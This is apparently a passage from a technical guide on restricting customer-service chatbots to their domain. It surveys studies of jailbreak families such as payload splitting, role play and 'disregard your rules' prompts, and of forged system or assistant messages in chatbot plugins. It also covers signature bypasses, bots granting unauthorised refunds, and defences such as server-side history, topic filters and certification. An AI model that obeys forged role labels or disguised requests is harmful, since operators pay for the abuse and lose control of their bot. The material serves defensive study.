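Once a bot has answered an off-domain request, its answer stays in the conversation as an example of what the bot does. *OffTopicEval* measured the effect by giving each model a reworded off-domain question it had accepted before, then a second off-domain question, either plain or reworded. The table shows the percentage of second questions each model refused, alongside its usual refusal rate.

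| Model | Plain, normally | Plain, after a lapse | Reworded, normally | Reworded, after a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.60 | 52.99 | 68.92 | 2.79 |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.55 | 58.67 | 66.69 | 8.28 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.90 | 80.64 | 94.89 | 69.54 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.66 | 99.06 | 74.16 | 23.28 |
| Mistral 24B | 99.86 | 99.27 | 92.92 | 29.17 |

Once Llama-3.3 had answered one out-of-domain question, it refused barely half of the plain ones, down from nearly all. A user who disguises one request may therefore not need to disguise the next. Gemma-3 and Mistral kept refusing plain questions, but all five models refused far fewer reworded ones. The presence of an earlier turn is unlikely to explain drops this large, because earlier turns with ordinary banking questions had little effect on how often the models refused plain questions.

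The test included no closed models and covered only the human-resources bot, where refusal rates were already much higher. Llama-3.3 normally refused 69% of reworded questions there, compared with an average of 4% across all 21 bots. The same model can evidently behave very differently from one bot to another, so an operator can't infer much about a particular bot from its model's average.

If one lapse makes another more likely, one refusal might also make another more likely. Jordan cites a study in which attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall but in only 6.6% of those that opened with a refusal. This is weak evidence that the first refusal caused the difference, because the requests a model refuses at once may be those it would keep refusing anyway.

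Jordan's own experiment is more informative. Each model first received a request it was likely to refuse, then a smaller version of the same request. Salespeople and fundraisers use this technique on people, who are more likely to agree to the second request after turning down the first. Anthropic's larger models behaved the same way. Claude Opus 5 granted the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly, and 65.8% of the time after turning down the larger one. OpenAI's and Google's leading models became less willing, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 58.8% to 43.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.7% to 1.7%.

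These requests only asked for an opinion. Jordan repeated the test with requests that models had refused in public benchmarks, many of which sought something usable, such as code or instructions. No model became significantly more willing, and Opus 5 became 13 points less willing. People who want free programming work are asking for something usable, so they probably gain little from this technique. dusoft's second message also took a different approach, changing the subject of the story instead of asking for less.

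*BLINDSPOT* (2026) extends this kind of measurement to long tasks in which the model uses tools. It covers 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and one of its eight measures is how often a model fails after refusing. It also tracks how unsafe failures build up from turn to turn, which a test of single replies can't measure.

### Customers who want more than the policy allows

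Some customers stay on the subject and try to get a refund, an upgrade or a waived fee that they aren't entitled to. A domain restriction doesn't stop them, because handling such requests is part of the bot's job. They are trying to get around a limit on the bot's authority, and they use many of the same methods as users who take the bot off topic.

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested this with 100 scripted messages, ten in each of ten service domains that included an airline, a bank, a hotel and a healthcare portal. Some scripts asked for other people's private details instead of money. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 answered them. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also scored each reply from 0 for an outright refusal to 5 for full compliance, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

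The scripts fell into five families, and the success rates below allow for differences between domains, models and judges.

| Family | What the customer does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Breaks the request into harmless-looking parts and has the bot put them together | 26.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | Adds pressure, extra conditions or meaningless characters to the end of a request | 19.3% |
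| Role play | Claims a position of authority or gives the bot a new role | 12.3% |
| Obfuscation | Hides the request in a code or unusual formatting | 12.3% |
| Instruction manipulation | Tells the bot to disregard its rules | 10.2% |

Splitting probably works for much the same reason as disguise, because no single part of the message looks like something to refuse. Telling the bot to disregard its rules did worst. Ashley Beauchamp used this approach on DPD's bot in 2024, and providers have had years to train models against it. The ranking hardly changed with the judge. However, each family had only 20 scripts, and Zhang calls the last family "instruction manipulation" in one place and "prompt leakage" in another.

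Success rates varied more by domain than by technique. Attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the airline's bot and 28% against the hotel's, but only 2–6% of the time against the bots for healthcare, housing and second-hand goods. Zhang wrote different scripts and a different system prompt for each domain, so these rates don't show that airlines are the riskiest business. The online store's prompt prohibits the bot from creating discounts, changing roles or following encoded instructions. The airline's prompt has none of these rules and tells the bot to be agreeable and reassuring.

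The success rates also overstate the damage. The models had no tools, so they could not issue a refund, and a reply that agreed to the request but admitted it lacked the access to carry it out still scored 4. But Zhang judged only the first reply, and a customer who kept arguing might have succeeded more often.

DeepSeek v3.2 complied in 26.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 22.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.0%, GPT-4o in 8.5% and Claude Opus 4.1 in 6.5%. GPT-5 complied more than twice as often as the older GPT-4o. *OffTopicEval* reports a similar result, with GPT-5 refusing 63% of the reworded questions and GPT-4o mini 93%. More capable models may comply more often because they are better at reassembling a split request or decoding a hidden one. If so, an operator who upgrades to a stronger model should repeat any tests of disguised requests, even if the old model passed them.

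## Protecting the conversation record and message roles

The methods described so far rely on the customer typing something into the chat window that the model mishandles. Other failures happen in the web software around the model, and a better model or a better-worded rule does little to prevent them. For example, a chatbot plugin for online shops let anyone send requests billed to the shop owner's account, according to *CVE-2026-15241* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

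The most important failure for a domain restriction is letting visitors alter the conversation record, which the software resends to the model with every message. They can then change what the bot appears to have said or add instructions that appear to come from the operator.

### Where plugins keep the conversation

HTTP is the protocol browsers use to request web pages. It keeps no record of earlier requests, and neither does the model, so a chatbot has to store the conversation and retrieve it when the next message arrives. Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, three avoid this by using WebSocket, a protocol that holds one connection open for the whole chat. The other 14 send ordinary HTTP requests. Six of them store the conversation on the site's server, the vendor's server or the model provider's systems. The remaining eight keep it in the visitor's browser, which sends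 back some or all of it with every new message.

Leaving the record in the browser means the developer doesn't have to run a database and any server can handle any request. Most model providers also rely on the caller to send the full history, a design that Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) attributes to scalability. This is safe for a support bot as long as the history is kept on the operator's or vendor's own server, which customers can't alter. It is unsafe if that server passes on whatever history the browser supplies, because the visitor controls what the browser sends.

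The eight plugins did this without checking that the returned history matched the real one. They accounted for about 8,000 of the 10,417 sites in the August 2024 survey. If the share of working bots was the same as in the researchers' spot check, about 5,000 of those sites had a live bot. Seven plugins accepted forged bot and operator messages, and the eighth accepted only forged bot messages. Kaya and colleagues used this flaw on real sites to extract the 219 system prompts discussed earlier.

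*Wild Chatbots*, an early poster from the same project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, reported the flaw in eight of 20 plugins, on more than 1,500 sites in a smaller scan. It also raised the possibility that someone could combine the vulnerable bots into a general-purpose network. Hundreds of small businesses would then be paying for that person's use of a language model.

### Why a forged label defeats the instruction hierarchy

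Providers teach the instruction hierarchy with training examples in which a user's message tries to override a system message and the model refuses. Suppose a visitor tells Copperwick's bot that it may now write programs. The message has the user label and conflicts with the shop's rule, so a well-trained model declines.

If the visitor instead inserts the same permission into the record as a system message, the model receives two instructions that both seem to come from Copperwick, and the shop's real rule no longer outranks the other one. Even a model that applied the hierarchy perfectly would have no reason to treat the forged instruction as the customer's. Kaya and colleagues point out that the attacker has to change only one token, the role label, to produce an input the training did not prepare the model for. More training against overreaching users is unlikely to help, because the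 forged message doesn't appear to come from a user.

A forged assistant message gives the visitor less authority than a forged system message, since the system prompt still outranks the bot's own replies. But *OffTopicEval* found that one off-domain answer makes the next more likely, and a visitor who can write the bot's replies can forge that first answer instead of tricking the bot into giving it.

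### The effect on the coding task

Kaya and colleagues measured the advantage in their simulated water-bottle shop, using the loose, general and specific system prompts described earlier. This time they put the claim that the bot's role had changed in a forged system or assistant message, then made an ordinary request for the program. They tested forged system messages only on the five OpenAI models, because Anthropic's and Google's models accept only one system message, at the start, and a plugin that tries to add another usually gets an error.

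The table shows the average number of successes in ten attempts.

| Role of the attacker's message | Models | Loose prompt | General prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System (forged) | 5 OpenAI | 9.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Assistant (forged) | 5 OpenAI | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Assistant (forged) | 3 Anthropic | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Assistant (forged) | 3 Google | 9.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Assistant (forged) | All 11 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
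| User (ordinary message) | All 11 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the loose prompt, forged system messages succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, while ordinary messages never succeeded on the same five models. The general ban on unrelated tasks reduced the number of successful forged-message runs to 31, and a ban that named coding reduced it to 12. Ten of those 12 came from GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote the program every time it received a forged message, under all three prompts.

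The average of 5.9 for forged assistant messages covers all 11 models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 9.8 for forged system messages. On the five OpenAI models alone, the assistant figure is 5.2. The specific prompt stopped every forged assistant message on the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The remaining 17 successes were all on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Forged assistant messages succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash once in ten attempts under the general prompt but eight times under the specific one. The researchers don't explain why the stricter wording did worse. An operator could discover such an effect only by testing the exact combination of model and prompt.

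The live test covered only system prompt disclosure, so the coding figures come entirely from the simulation, which used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models follow the instruction hierarchy better, but that probably doesn't protect them from forged system messages, because their training rewards obeying the system role.

### How the vendors responded

Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to all eight vendors in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The vendor of the most popular plugin moved message handling to its own server by December, when it also issued the templates that forbid coding. About 4,000 of the 8,000 affected sites used that plugin. Their owners probably had little or nothing to update, because chats on the plugin already passed through the vendor's systems.

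The vendor of the second most popular plugin, used on about 2,400 sites, acknowledged the flaw but kept the design. It said some features depend on modifying messages, which made a fix "a delicate balance". The plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message. An owner who reads the log may notice the abuse, but the bot still answers forged messages at the owner's expense.

The other two vendors to reply fixed or partly fixed different weaknesses that the researchers had reported. The remaining four did not reply. The seven plugins without a fix were on about 5,700 sites in the April 2025 survey, and no later fix for any of them is known.

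The two most popular of these plugins for WordPress each already had more than ten publicly recorded vulnerabilities of familiar kinds, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a site to run database commands. Security researchers had evidently been examining them, yet for nearly two years nobody noticed that the plugins did not check the conversation history.

### Keeping the record on a server

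The most complete remedy is to have the browser send only the customer's new message and a conversation ID. The server loads its own copy of the record, adds the new text under the user role, calls the model and saves the reply. A visitor then can't forge, delete or reorder anything in the record. According to Microsoft, ChatGPT and its own Copilot keep the conversation on their servers, so they aren't susceptible to this kind of forgery. The operator or vendor has to pay for a database, protect the stored chats and decide when to delete them, but a company that wants to review its bot's conversations has to store them anyway.

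Developers who build their own bot may get the weaker design by default. In a popular toolkit from the web company Vercel, the chat component sends every message from the browser unless the developer changes the setting, according to Vercel's *useChat*. Vercel's *Chatbot Message Persistence* suggests sending only the last message once the server stores the history, to reduce the amount of data sent. Changing the browser code isn't enough for security, because a visitor can still send a full history by hand. The server also has to ignore everything except the new message.

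Storing the record on a server creates a different risk, because one visitor may get into another's conversation. In Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations run themselves, any user who knew the identifier of someone else's chat could continue it, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2726* (2026). The identifier is part of the chat's web address, so it was not well hidden. Version 0.9.0, released in April 2026, added an ownership check, according to Corgea's *Open WebUI has Broken Access Control for Completions API*. WPBot, a support plugin for WordPress, let visitors delete stored chats without logging in, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15106* (2026). That flaw became public in July 2026.

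Most customers who use a support bot have no account, so the server has to recognise them some other way. In its guidance for AG-UI, a protocol that connects chat windows to AI agents, Microsoft advises developers to generate long random session identifiers on the server and to verify who owns a session before processing a request.

The security company Snyk notes that an attacker could also rewrite the stored record through SQL injection or with leaked database credentials. But this requires breaking into the site, which is considerably harder than editing a request from one's own browser.

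### Leaving the record with the provider

The model's provider can also store the conversation, which saves the operator from building a database. Kaya and colleagues recommended OpenAI's Threads for this purpose, but OpenAI shut down the service that included Threads on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. Conversations, which replaced Threads, stores tool calls and their results as well as messages.

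The change also exposed a drawback of this approach, because operators can no longer retrieve their old threads from OpenAI. According to the guide, they should use messages they have stored themselves. An operator whose only copy was with OpenAI has therefore lost the history.

Provider storage protects the record only if a visitor can't choose which conversation to open. The guide's sample chat application keeps OpenAI's identifier on the operator's server and looks it up using a session identifier sent with the request. The sample does not check that the session belongs to the person sending the message. That is reasonable in a short example, but an operator who copies it has to add the check.

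### Signing the messages

An operator who doesn't want to store conversations can leave them in the browser and sign them. The server uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and sends the code to the browser with the message. When the message comes back, the server computes the code again and rejects the message if the codes don't match. A visitor without the key can't produce a valid code for a forged message. Kaya and colleagues and Microsoft both suggest signing as an alternative to server storage. It needs no database and little computing, but it is easier to get wrong.

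*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a test of Eurostar's chatbot by Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners. The browser sent the whole conversation on every turn, and messages that passed Eurostar's content checks received a signature. But the server verified the signature only on the newest message, so Donald could make that message harmless and rewrite the earlier ones. He got the bot to reveal which model it used and what its system prompt contained.

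Donald reported the flaw in June 2025 and heard nothing for weeks. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced its system for receiving such reports, and at first said it had no record of his. Pen Test Partners confirmed fixes before publishing, although Donald wrote that he still did not know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue. The damage was small because Eurostar had not connected the bot to its customer database, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*.

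Checking every signature would have stopped Donald's edits, but the signature should also cover each message's role as well as its text. Otherwise, a visitor could relabel their own message from user to system. The signature should also include the conversation's identifier and the message's position, or a visitor could reuse signed messages from another chat or reorder them.

Even then, a visitor can return an older copy of the conversation in which every signature is valid. If the bot refuses a request, the visitor could drop the refusal and try again from the previous turn, as often as they like. To prevent this, the server has to record at least how far each conversation has got, so it might as well store the whole conversation.

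### Accepting only the customer's words

The easiest fix is for the server to reject any message from the browser that doesn't have the user role. This takes a few lines of code and stops forged system messages, which were the most effective forgeries in the coding test. It also stops forged assistant messages, but it discards the genuine ones too. Without its own replies, the bot can't tell what a customer means by "the second pan you suggested". The rule therefore works best when the server keeps a record of the conversation and supplies the bot's replies from it.

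For AG-UI, Microsoft recommends putting an operator-controlled server between the browser and the agent. The server should accept only message text and simple preferences, and build everything else itself. If visitors could send other fields to a bot with tools, they might add a false tool result or a new tool whose description contains instructions.

Some software now enforces part of the rule. Vercel's AI SDK used to accept system messages in the conversation without a warning, which the security company Aikido (2026) rated a medium risk for applications that pass visitors' input straight through. Version 6.0.170 added a warning, and version 7 rejects such messages by default. Vercel's *Migrate AI SDK 6.x to 7.0* explains that a user who can edit the conversation could otherwise override the system prompt. Developers can turn the check off to keep old chats working. The check does not cover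 forged assistant messages, so an application that accepts the browser's history is still open to the kind of forgery that succeeded 59% of the time under the loose prompt.

If Copperwick buys a plugin, it should choose one that keeps conversations on a server and ask the vendor to confirm this. If it builds its own bot, it should store the record itself and accept only the customer's text. This takes little more work than signing and leaves fewer details to get wrong.

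Ye and colleagues found that models give weight to style, so a model may not respect labels even when they are correct. Software developer Simon Willison, who reviewed their work in August 2026, saw it as bad news for any attempt to separate trusted text from a user's. A visitor can imitate the style of a system message without forging anything, although ordinary messages rarely succeeded in the coding test.

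## Adding checks beyond the system prompt

Even with a well-written rule and a conversation record that visitors can't edit, the model decides how to handle each request. An operator can add a reminder to every message, use a second model as a monitor, retrain the model, or stop the model from writing its own replies. Each option fails in a different way, and several make the chatbot turn away customers it would have served with the rule alone.

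### A reminder after the customer's message

*OffTopicEval* suggests that an off-domain request weakens the system prompt by coming last. If so, the simplest remedy is for the server to add a sentence after the request. The researchers tried two such sentences. One tells the model to "forget the above text and focus on the system prompt" before responding. The other asks the model to restate the request in its shortest form and then respond, so that an algebra problem disguised as a question about bank interest becomes plain algebra again.

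The table shows the results in English as rounded percentages. "Focus" is the reminder about the system prompt, and "restate" is the other one.

| Model | Genuine accepted: no reminder | Restate | Focus | Reworded off-domain refused: no reminder | Restate | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100 | 91 | 98 | 4 | 37 | 85 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 85 | 89 | 86 | 24 | 73 | 97 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95 | 91 | 84 | 28 | 75 | 80 |
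| Mistral 24B | 73 | 76 | 80 | 76 | 89 | 99 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74 | 93 | 37 | 18 | 19 | 69 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 63 | 75 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97 | 82 | 57 | 37 | 71 | 94 |

The focus reminder raised Llama-3.3's overall score from 54 to 95, and the model still accepted 98% of genuine questions. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite turn away more than 40% of genuine customers, and its score fell from 80 to 71. The paper concludes that reminders strengthen refusals "without materially compromising helpfulness", which is true for some rows in its tables but badly wrong for others.

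The focus reminder's effect also varied by language. With it, Mistral accepted slightly more genuine questions in English, but its acceptance rate fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. An operator who tested only in English could have adopted the reminder without noticing these drops.

The researchers don't explain these collapses. Some models may follow "forget the above text" literally and discard the customer's question along with everything else. A milder reminder that repeats the list of allowed tasks might avoid this, though nobody seems to have tested one on the same questions.

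Adding a 20-token reminder to each of 100,000 messages uses two million more input tokens, which cost only $2 at the GPT-6.1 Terra prices quoted earlier. Restating costs a little more because the model has to write the restatement, which the server should remove before the customer sees the reply.

The researchers put the reminder at the end of the user's message, where it has no more authority than the customer's own words. A customer could end their message by saying that any sentence after it is a mistake. OpenAI's separate instructions field looks like a better place for the reminder, and Copperwick could also repeat a sentence of its rule there. The test also used a fixed set of disguised questions that nobody rewrote to defeat the reminder, so a determined user would probably be refused less often than the test questions were.

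### A separate check on requests and answers

A topic classifier is a second model, or a second call to the same one, that checks only whether a message belongs to the chatbot's domain. It can run on the request, the answer, or both.

Checking the request first saves money, because the bot never runs on messages that fail the check. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a bot for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public database. Before the bot searches its documents, a cheap model call labels each message on-topic or off-topic. The filter accepts questions about depositing structures and structural biology. It also accepts greetings, which a stricter filter might reject. It rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam.

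The classifier's instructions need to cover unclear messages. In *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2025), the classifier is prompted to sort text into law, finance, health or "other", and to put anything that does not clearly belong to the first three into "other". That default suits a system where a wrong answer is worse than no answer. A shop would probably want to let unclear messages through to the bot instead, since the bot still has its own rule.

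A request check has two weaknesses that an answer check partly covers. First, it gives one verdict on the whole message, so a customer can combine a furniture question with an unrelated one and get both through. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this trick. Second, a customer can disguise a request for a Python program to get it past the request check, but the program is still recognizable in the answer. However, an answer check runs after the operator has paid to generate the program, and it can't finish until the whole reply is written, so the customer has to wait.

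### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose Copperwick's bot receives 100,000 messages and 1% of them are off-domain. The shop installs a filter that catches 95% of off-domain messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The filter flags 950 of the 1,000 off-domain messages, but it also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 genuine ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged messages come from real customers.

In general, if *p* is the off-domain share, *c* the share of those the filter catches and *f* the share of genuine messages it wrongly flags, then

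> share of flags that are right = *p* × *c* ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Catching more abuse barely helps, because even a filter that missed nothing would be right in only about a third of its flags. To be right half the time, Copperwick's filter would have to cut its wrong flags from 2% to just under 1%. The share of flags that are right also depends heavily on how much abuse there is. If someone points a script at the bot and the off-domain share rises to 10%, the same filter is right 84% of the time. A filter can therefore be worthwhile during an attack but not in a quiet month.

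A customer's chance of being wrongly refused at least once grows with each message. If the errors were independent, a customer who sent five messages would have a 9.6% chance of at least one wrong refusal.

The computing saved may not cover the filter's own cost. If each check reads 300 tokens and writes five at the same Terra prices, checking 100,000 messages costs about $32. The filter would save about the same amount if each of the 950 blocked messages would otherwise have produced a 6,000-token program at 3.4 cents, but the bot would have refused many of them anyway. A smaller model would make the check cheaper, but at a 1% abuse rate the money is trivial either way, and the 1,980 wrongly blocked customers matter more.

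### How well topic filters work

Filters that have been tested fall well short of 95% and 2%. The most relevant test is in *Fence* (2026), in which Lakara, Shi and Silavong of JPMorgan built an off-topic filter for a bot that answers questions about a cash management product. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a very small open-weight model, on 250 real customer queries and 250 off-topic queries written by a language model. A second model tried to tell the invented queries from the real ones, and the researchers used its explanations to improve the prompt that generated the invented ones. They tested the filter on 200 real queries labelled by people, 46 of which were off-topic.

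The filter classified 76% of them correctly, while one that labelled everything on-topic would have scored 77%. Lakara and colleagues therefore also report macro F1, which averages a filter's separate scores on on-topic and off-topic queries. A filter that ignores the rarer kind can score at most 0.5. Their filter scored 0.66. The same small model without the training scored 0.44, as would a filter that never flags anything.

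These scores imply that the trained filter caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 genuine ones. At those rates, it would correctly flag roughly 480 of Copperwick's 100,000 messages and wrongly flag roughly 15,400.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prompted to do the same job, scored 0.45, which implies that it caught only about two of the 46. That seems to conflict with the results in *OffTopicEval*, where strong models refused nearly all plain off-domain questions. The most likely explanation is that the bank's off-topic queries were close to the allowed topics, such as questions about a neighbouring product, while exam questions about astronomy are easy to spot. In addition, another language model wrote GPT-5.2's prompt, and a person who knew the product might have written a better one.

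The bank's figures are rough because they come from one bot and 200 queries, but the queries came from real customers, unlike those in most published tests. An operator who wants a more general set of test conversations could start with the topic-following data described in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), which has 1,080 dialogues in nine domains with both on-topic and off-topic turns.

### Attackers who adapt

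A fixed test set can't show what happens when a person sees a refusal and tries again. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Gandalf the Red*, using a public game run by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Between October and November 2024, they collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. In one version of the game, the bot could discuss only certain topics, as a support bot would.

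Players faced three defences one at a time: a search for forbidden strings, a second model call that read both the message and the reply, and a long, strict system prompt. Those who beat all three reached a level that combined them. In the topic-restricted version, 6.4% of the players who attempted the combined level beat it. That rate is low for players who had already beaten each defence separately, but a single player who succeeds can share the method with others.

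The combination was better than its parts because the defences failed on different messages. When the researchers resubmitted the last prompt of each session to all three defences, only 14.5% of the attacks triggered every one. An operator who adds a second check should therefore choose one that works differently from the first, rather than another model with a similar prompt.

Their most useful finding for operators is that ending a session after three flags stopped 75% of the attacks that the other checks had missed. This rule would also rarely cut off genuine customers if wrong flags were independent. At a 2% rate of wrong flags, a customer who sends ten messages has about a one in 1,200 chance of collecting three. Someone who sends only off-domain requests to a filter that catches 95% of them has an 86% chance of three flags in the first three messages. Real errors are less evenly spread,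 because a customer with an unusual but legitimate problem keeps mentioning it. A visitor without an account can also open a new chat, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the operator can recognise returning visitors.

The players were trying to get a password rather than free programming work, and the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Pfister and colleagues also found that strict system prompts shortened the replies to ordinary requests, even when the bot didn't refuse them, which an operator who counts only refusals won't notice.

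### Training the model to refuse everything else

An operator can train a general model to refuse requests outside its scope instead of relying on external checks. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), from IBM Research, compares several ways of doing this on open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters.

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good answers to in-scope requests and on "I cannot answer that" for the others.
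- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows it both replies to each request and trains it to prefer the right one.
- A probe leaves the model alone and trains a small classifier to read its internal activity.
- Circuit breakers alter the model so that its internal activity on out-of-scope requests no longer resembles what it was, which breaks the answer, while its activity on in-scope requests stays put.

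In one experiment, researchers trained a 7B Mistral model to accept six kinds of text task, such as summarising, and to refuse maths and programming. In another, they did the reverse. They then tested the models on kinds of request that were on neither list, such as general questions and recipes. The table gives the average refusal rates as percentages.

| Method | Text bot: allowed tasks refused | Text bot: unfamiliar requests refused | Maths and code bot: allowed tasks refused | Maths and code bot: unfamiliar requests refused |
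|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10 | 42 | 16 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 28 | 0 | 52 |
| DPO | 1 | 54 | 1 | 78 |
| Probe | 19 | 91 | 4 | 93 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 | 79 | 16 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 | 54 | 26 | 64 |

All the trained methods refused at least 95% of the requests that resembled their training examples. But the fine-tuned text bot refused only 28% of unfamiliar requests, fewer than the untrained model with a system prompt. It had learned to refuse requests for maths and programming, but not for recipes.

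Yunis and colleagues found that more varied examples of what to refuse largely fixed this, and that the number of examples mattered much less. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. A shop could collect that many in an afternoon, but they would need to include essays, translations, recipes, legal questions and code, and users will always make requests the examples don't cover. Circuit breakers worked best when the examples were narrow, and they also held up better against adversarial prompts. But they were hard to tune, and small changes in the length of training could change the results a lot. The researchers recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are scarce.

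Probes and circuit breakers need access to the model's internals, so only operators who run an open-weight model can use them. Some providers let customers fine-tune their models, but an operator has to fine-tune again whenever it changes models, and perhaps when it starts selling something new. Results also vary widely around the averages depending on the kind of request, and nobody has repeated the comparison on the large models that providers sell today.

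Later work tries to get the effect without retraining by using activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity while it runs. *OffTopicEval* derived this adjustment by comparing a bot's normal prompt with an inverted version that told it to accept what it should refuse. The score of a small Qwen model acting as a bank's assistant rose from 54 to 71, but Phi-4 gained only three points. Each pairing of model and bot also needed its own search for the best setting. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that read images, and reports a better balance than earlier methods between refusing out-of-scope questions and answering the rest.

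### Domain certification

The options so far have been tested, but none comes with a guarantee, and a new trick can defeat any of them. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical limit on what a bot will say that holds whatever the user writes.

The guarantee applies to one reply at a time. A bot is certified at a level ε for a particular off-domain text, such as a set of instructions for tax fraud, if no message can make the bot produce that text with a probability above ε. The bot has a *domain certificate* at ε if this is true of every text its operator wants to forbid. Nobody can list all those texts, so in practice the operator certifies the bot against a sample of them.

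The method, VALID, uses two models. The first, *L*, is a capable general model that reads the customer's message and writes replies. The second, *G*, is a small "guide" model trained only on text from the domain. The guide only estimates how probable a given reply is as a piece of domain text, without access to the customer's message.

1. *L* reads the message *x* and writes a candidate reply *y*, which is *N* tokens long.
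2. The software works out *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability that *L* would write this reply to this message, and *G*(*y*), the probability that the guide would write it with no message at all.
3. If log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*) ÷ *G*(*y*)) is at most *k* × *N*, the customer gets the reply. The operator chooses *k*, which sets how much more probable than the guide *L* may find each token on average.
4. Otherwise the software discards the reply and *L* writes another, up to *T* attempts. If all of them fail, the bot declines to answer.

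The limit that follows is

> probability that the bot returns *y* ≤ *T* × 2^(*k* × *N*) × *G*(*y*)

The limit follows from the check in step 3. If *y* fails the check, the bot never returns it, so the limit holds. If *y* passes, *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*k* × *N*) × *G*(*y*). *L*(*y*|*x*) is also the chance that *L* writes *y* on any one attempt, so the chance that the bot returns *y* within *T* attempts is at most *T* × 2^(*k* × *N*) × *G*(*y*). This limit doesn't depend on *x*, so no message can raise it.

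Making *L* more likely to write an off-domain reply can also make the check reject it. Suppose the reply is ten tokens long, the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, *k* is 2 and the bot gets one attempt. The limit is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁴. If an attacker's message raises *L*'s probability to 0.9 per token, the bot discards the reply, because 0.9 is 90 times the guide's probability and the check allows at most four times. To get past the check, the attacker needs a message that keeps *L*'s probability at or below 0.04 per token. The chance of *L* writing all ten tokens is then at most 0.04¹⁰, which is again about 1 in 10¹⁴. An in-domain reply to which the guide gives 0.05 per token and *L* gives 0.1 passes, because the ratio is only two.

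### What certification costs and leaves open

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions. The medical bot used Llama-3-8B with a 184-million-parameter guide trained on about 200,000 medical question-and-answer pairs. The forbidden texts were answers to general-knowledge questions. With *k* set to best separate these from medical answers, the check rejected 99% of them and 1% of the medical answers.

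Stronger guarantees make the bot reject more good answers. To certify that no answer in the forbidden sample had more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing, the bot had to reject 15% of good medical answers. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on a standard medical test. Counting only the correct answers that the check would have let through, it scored 66.7% with the 1 in 100,000 guarantee and 47.7% with a 1 in 10 billion guarantee.

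Allowing more attempts recovers some of the lost answers and loosens the limit only in proportion to *T*, but it also costs money. If the check rejects 15% of replies to genuine questions and allows three attempts, a genuine question takes about 1.2 attempts on average. An off-domain request that fails every time uses all three. A user who asks for a 6,000-token program gets nothing, but the operator pays to generate three programs instead of one, about 10 cents in total at the earlier prices.

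The operator also has to train the guide, run it on every reply, and know the probability *L* gave to each token. Getting these probabilities is simple with an open-weight model but may not be possible through a provider's service. Copperwick has far fewer than 200,000 question-and-answer pairs about pans.

The guarantee also limits only the chance of each exact reply, while an attacker seldom cares about exact wording. If a program could be written in two ways at each of 200 points, it would have more than 10⁶⁰ versions. Each could have a chance of one in 10 billion or less, and the bot might still write one of them quite often. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits over all forbidden texts is impractical. The evidence that the method stops most off-domain replies is its 99% rejection rate, which is a test result like any other filter's. That test used texts much further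 from medicine than a spreadsheet formula is from a café's order for pans.

The proof requires that the guide not receive the customer's message, which causes another failure. In the researchers' example, a tax bot can properly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but the same reply also passes the check when a customer asks how often to shower. The researchers suggest training *L* to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the reply would include the word "shower" and the check could catch it.

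A small guide also captures little of a text's meaning, so it can't distinguish a true sentence from a false one that uses the same words. Harmful text that uses the domain's language gets through for the same reason. A message telling a customer that a refund is waiting and asking for a card number reads like any other message from a shop, so a guide trained on a shop's messages would give it a high probability.

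### Bots that choose from fixed replies or actions

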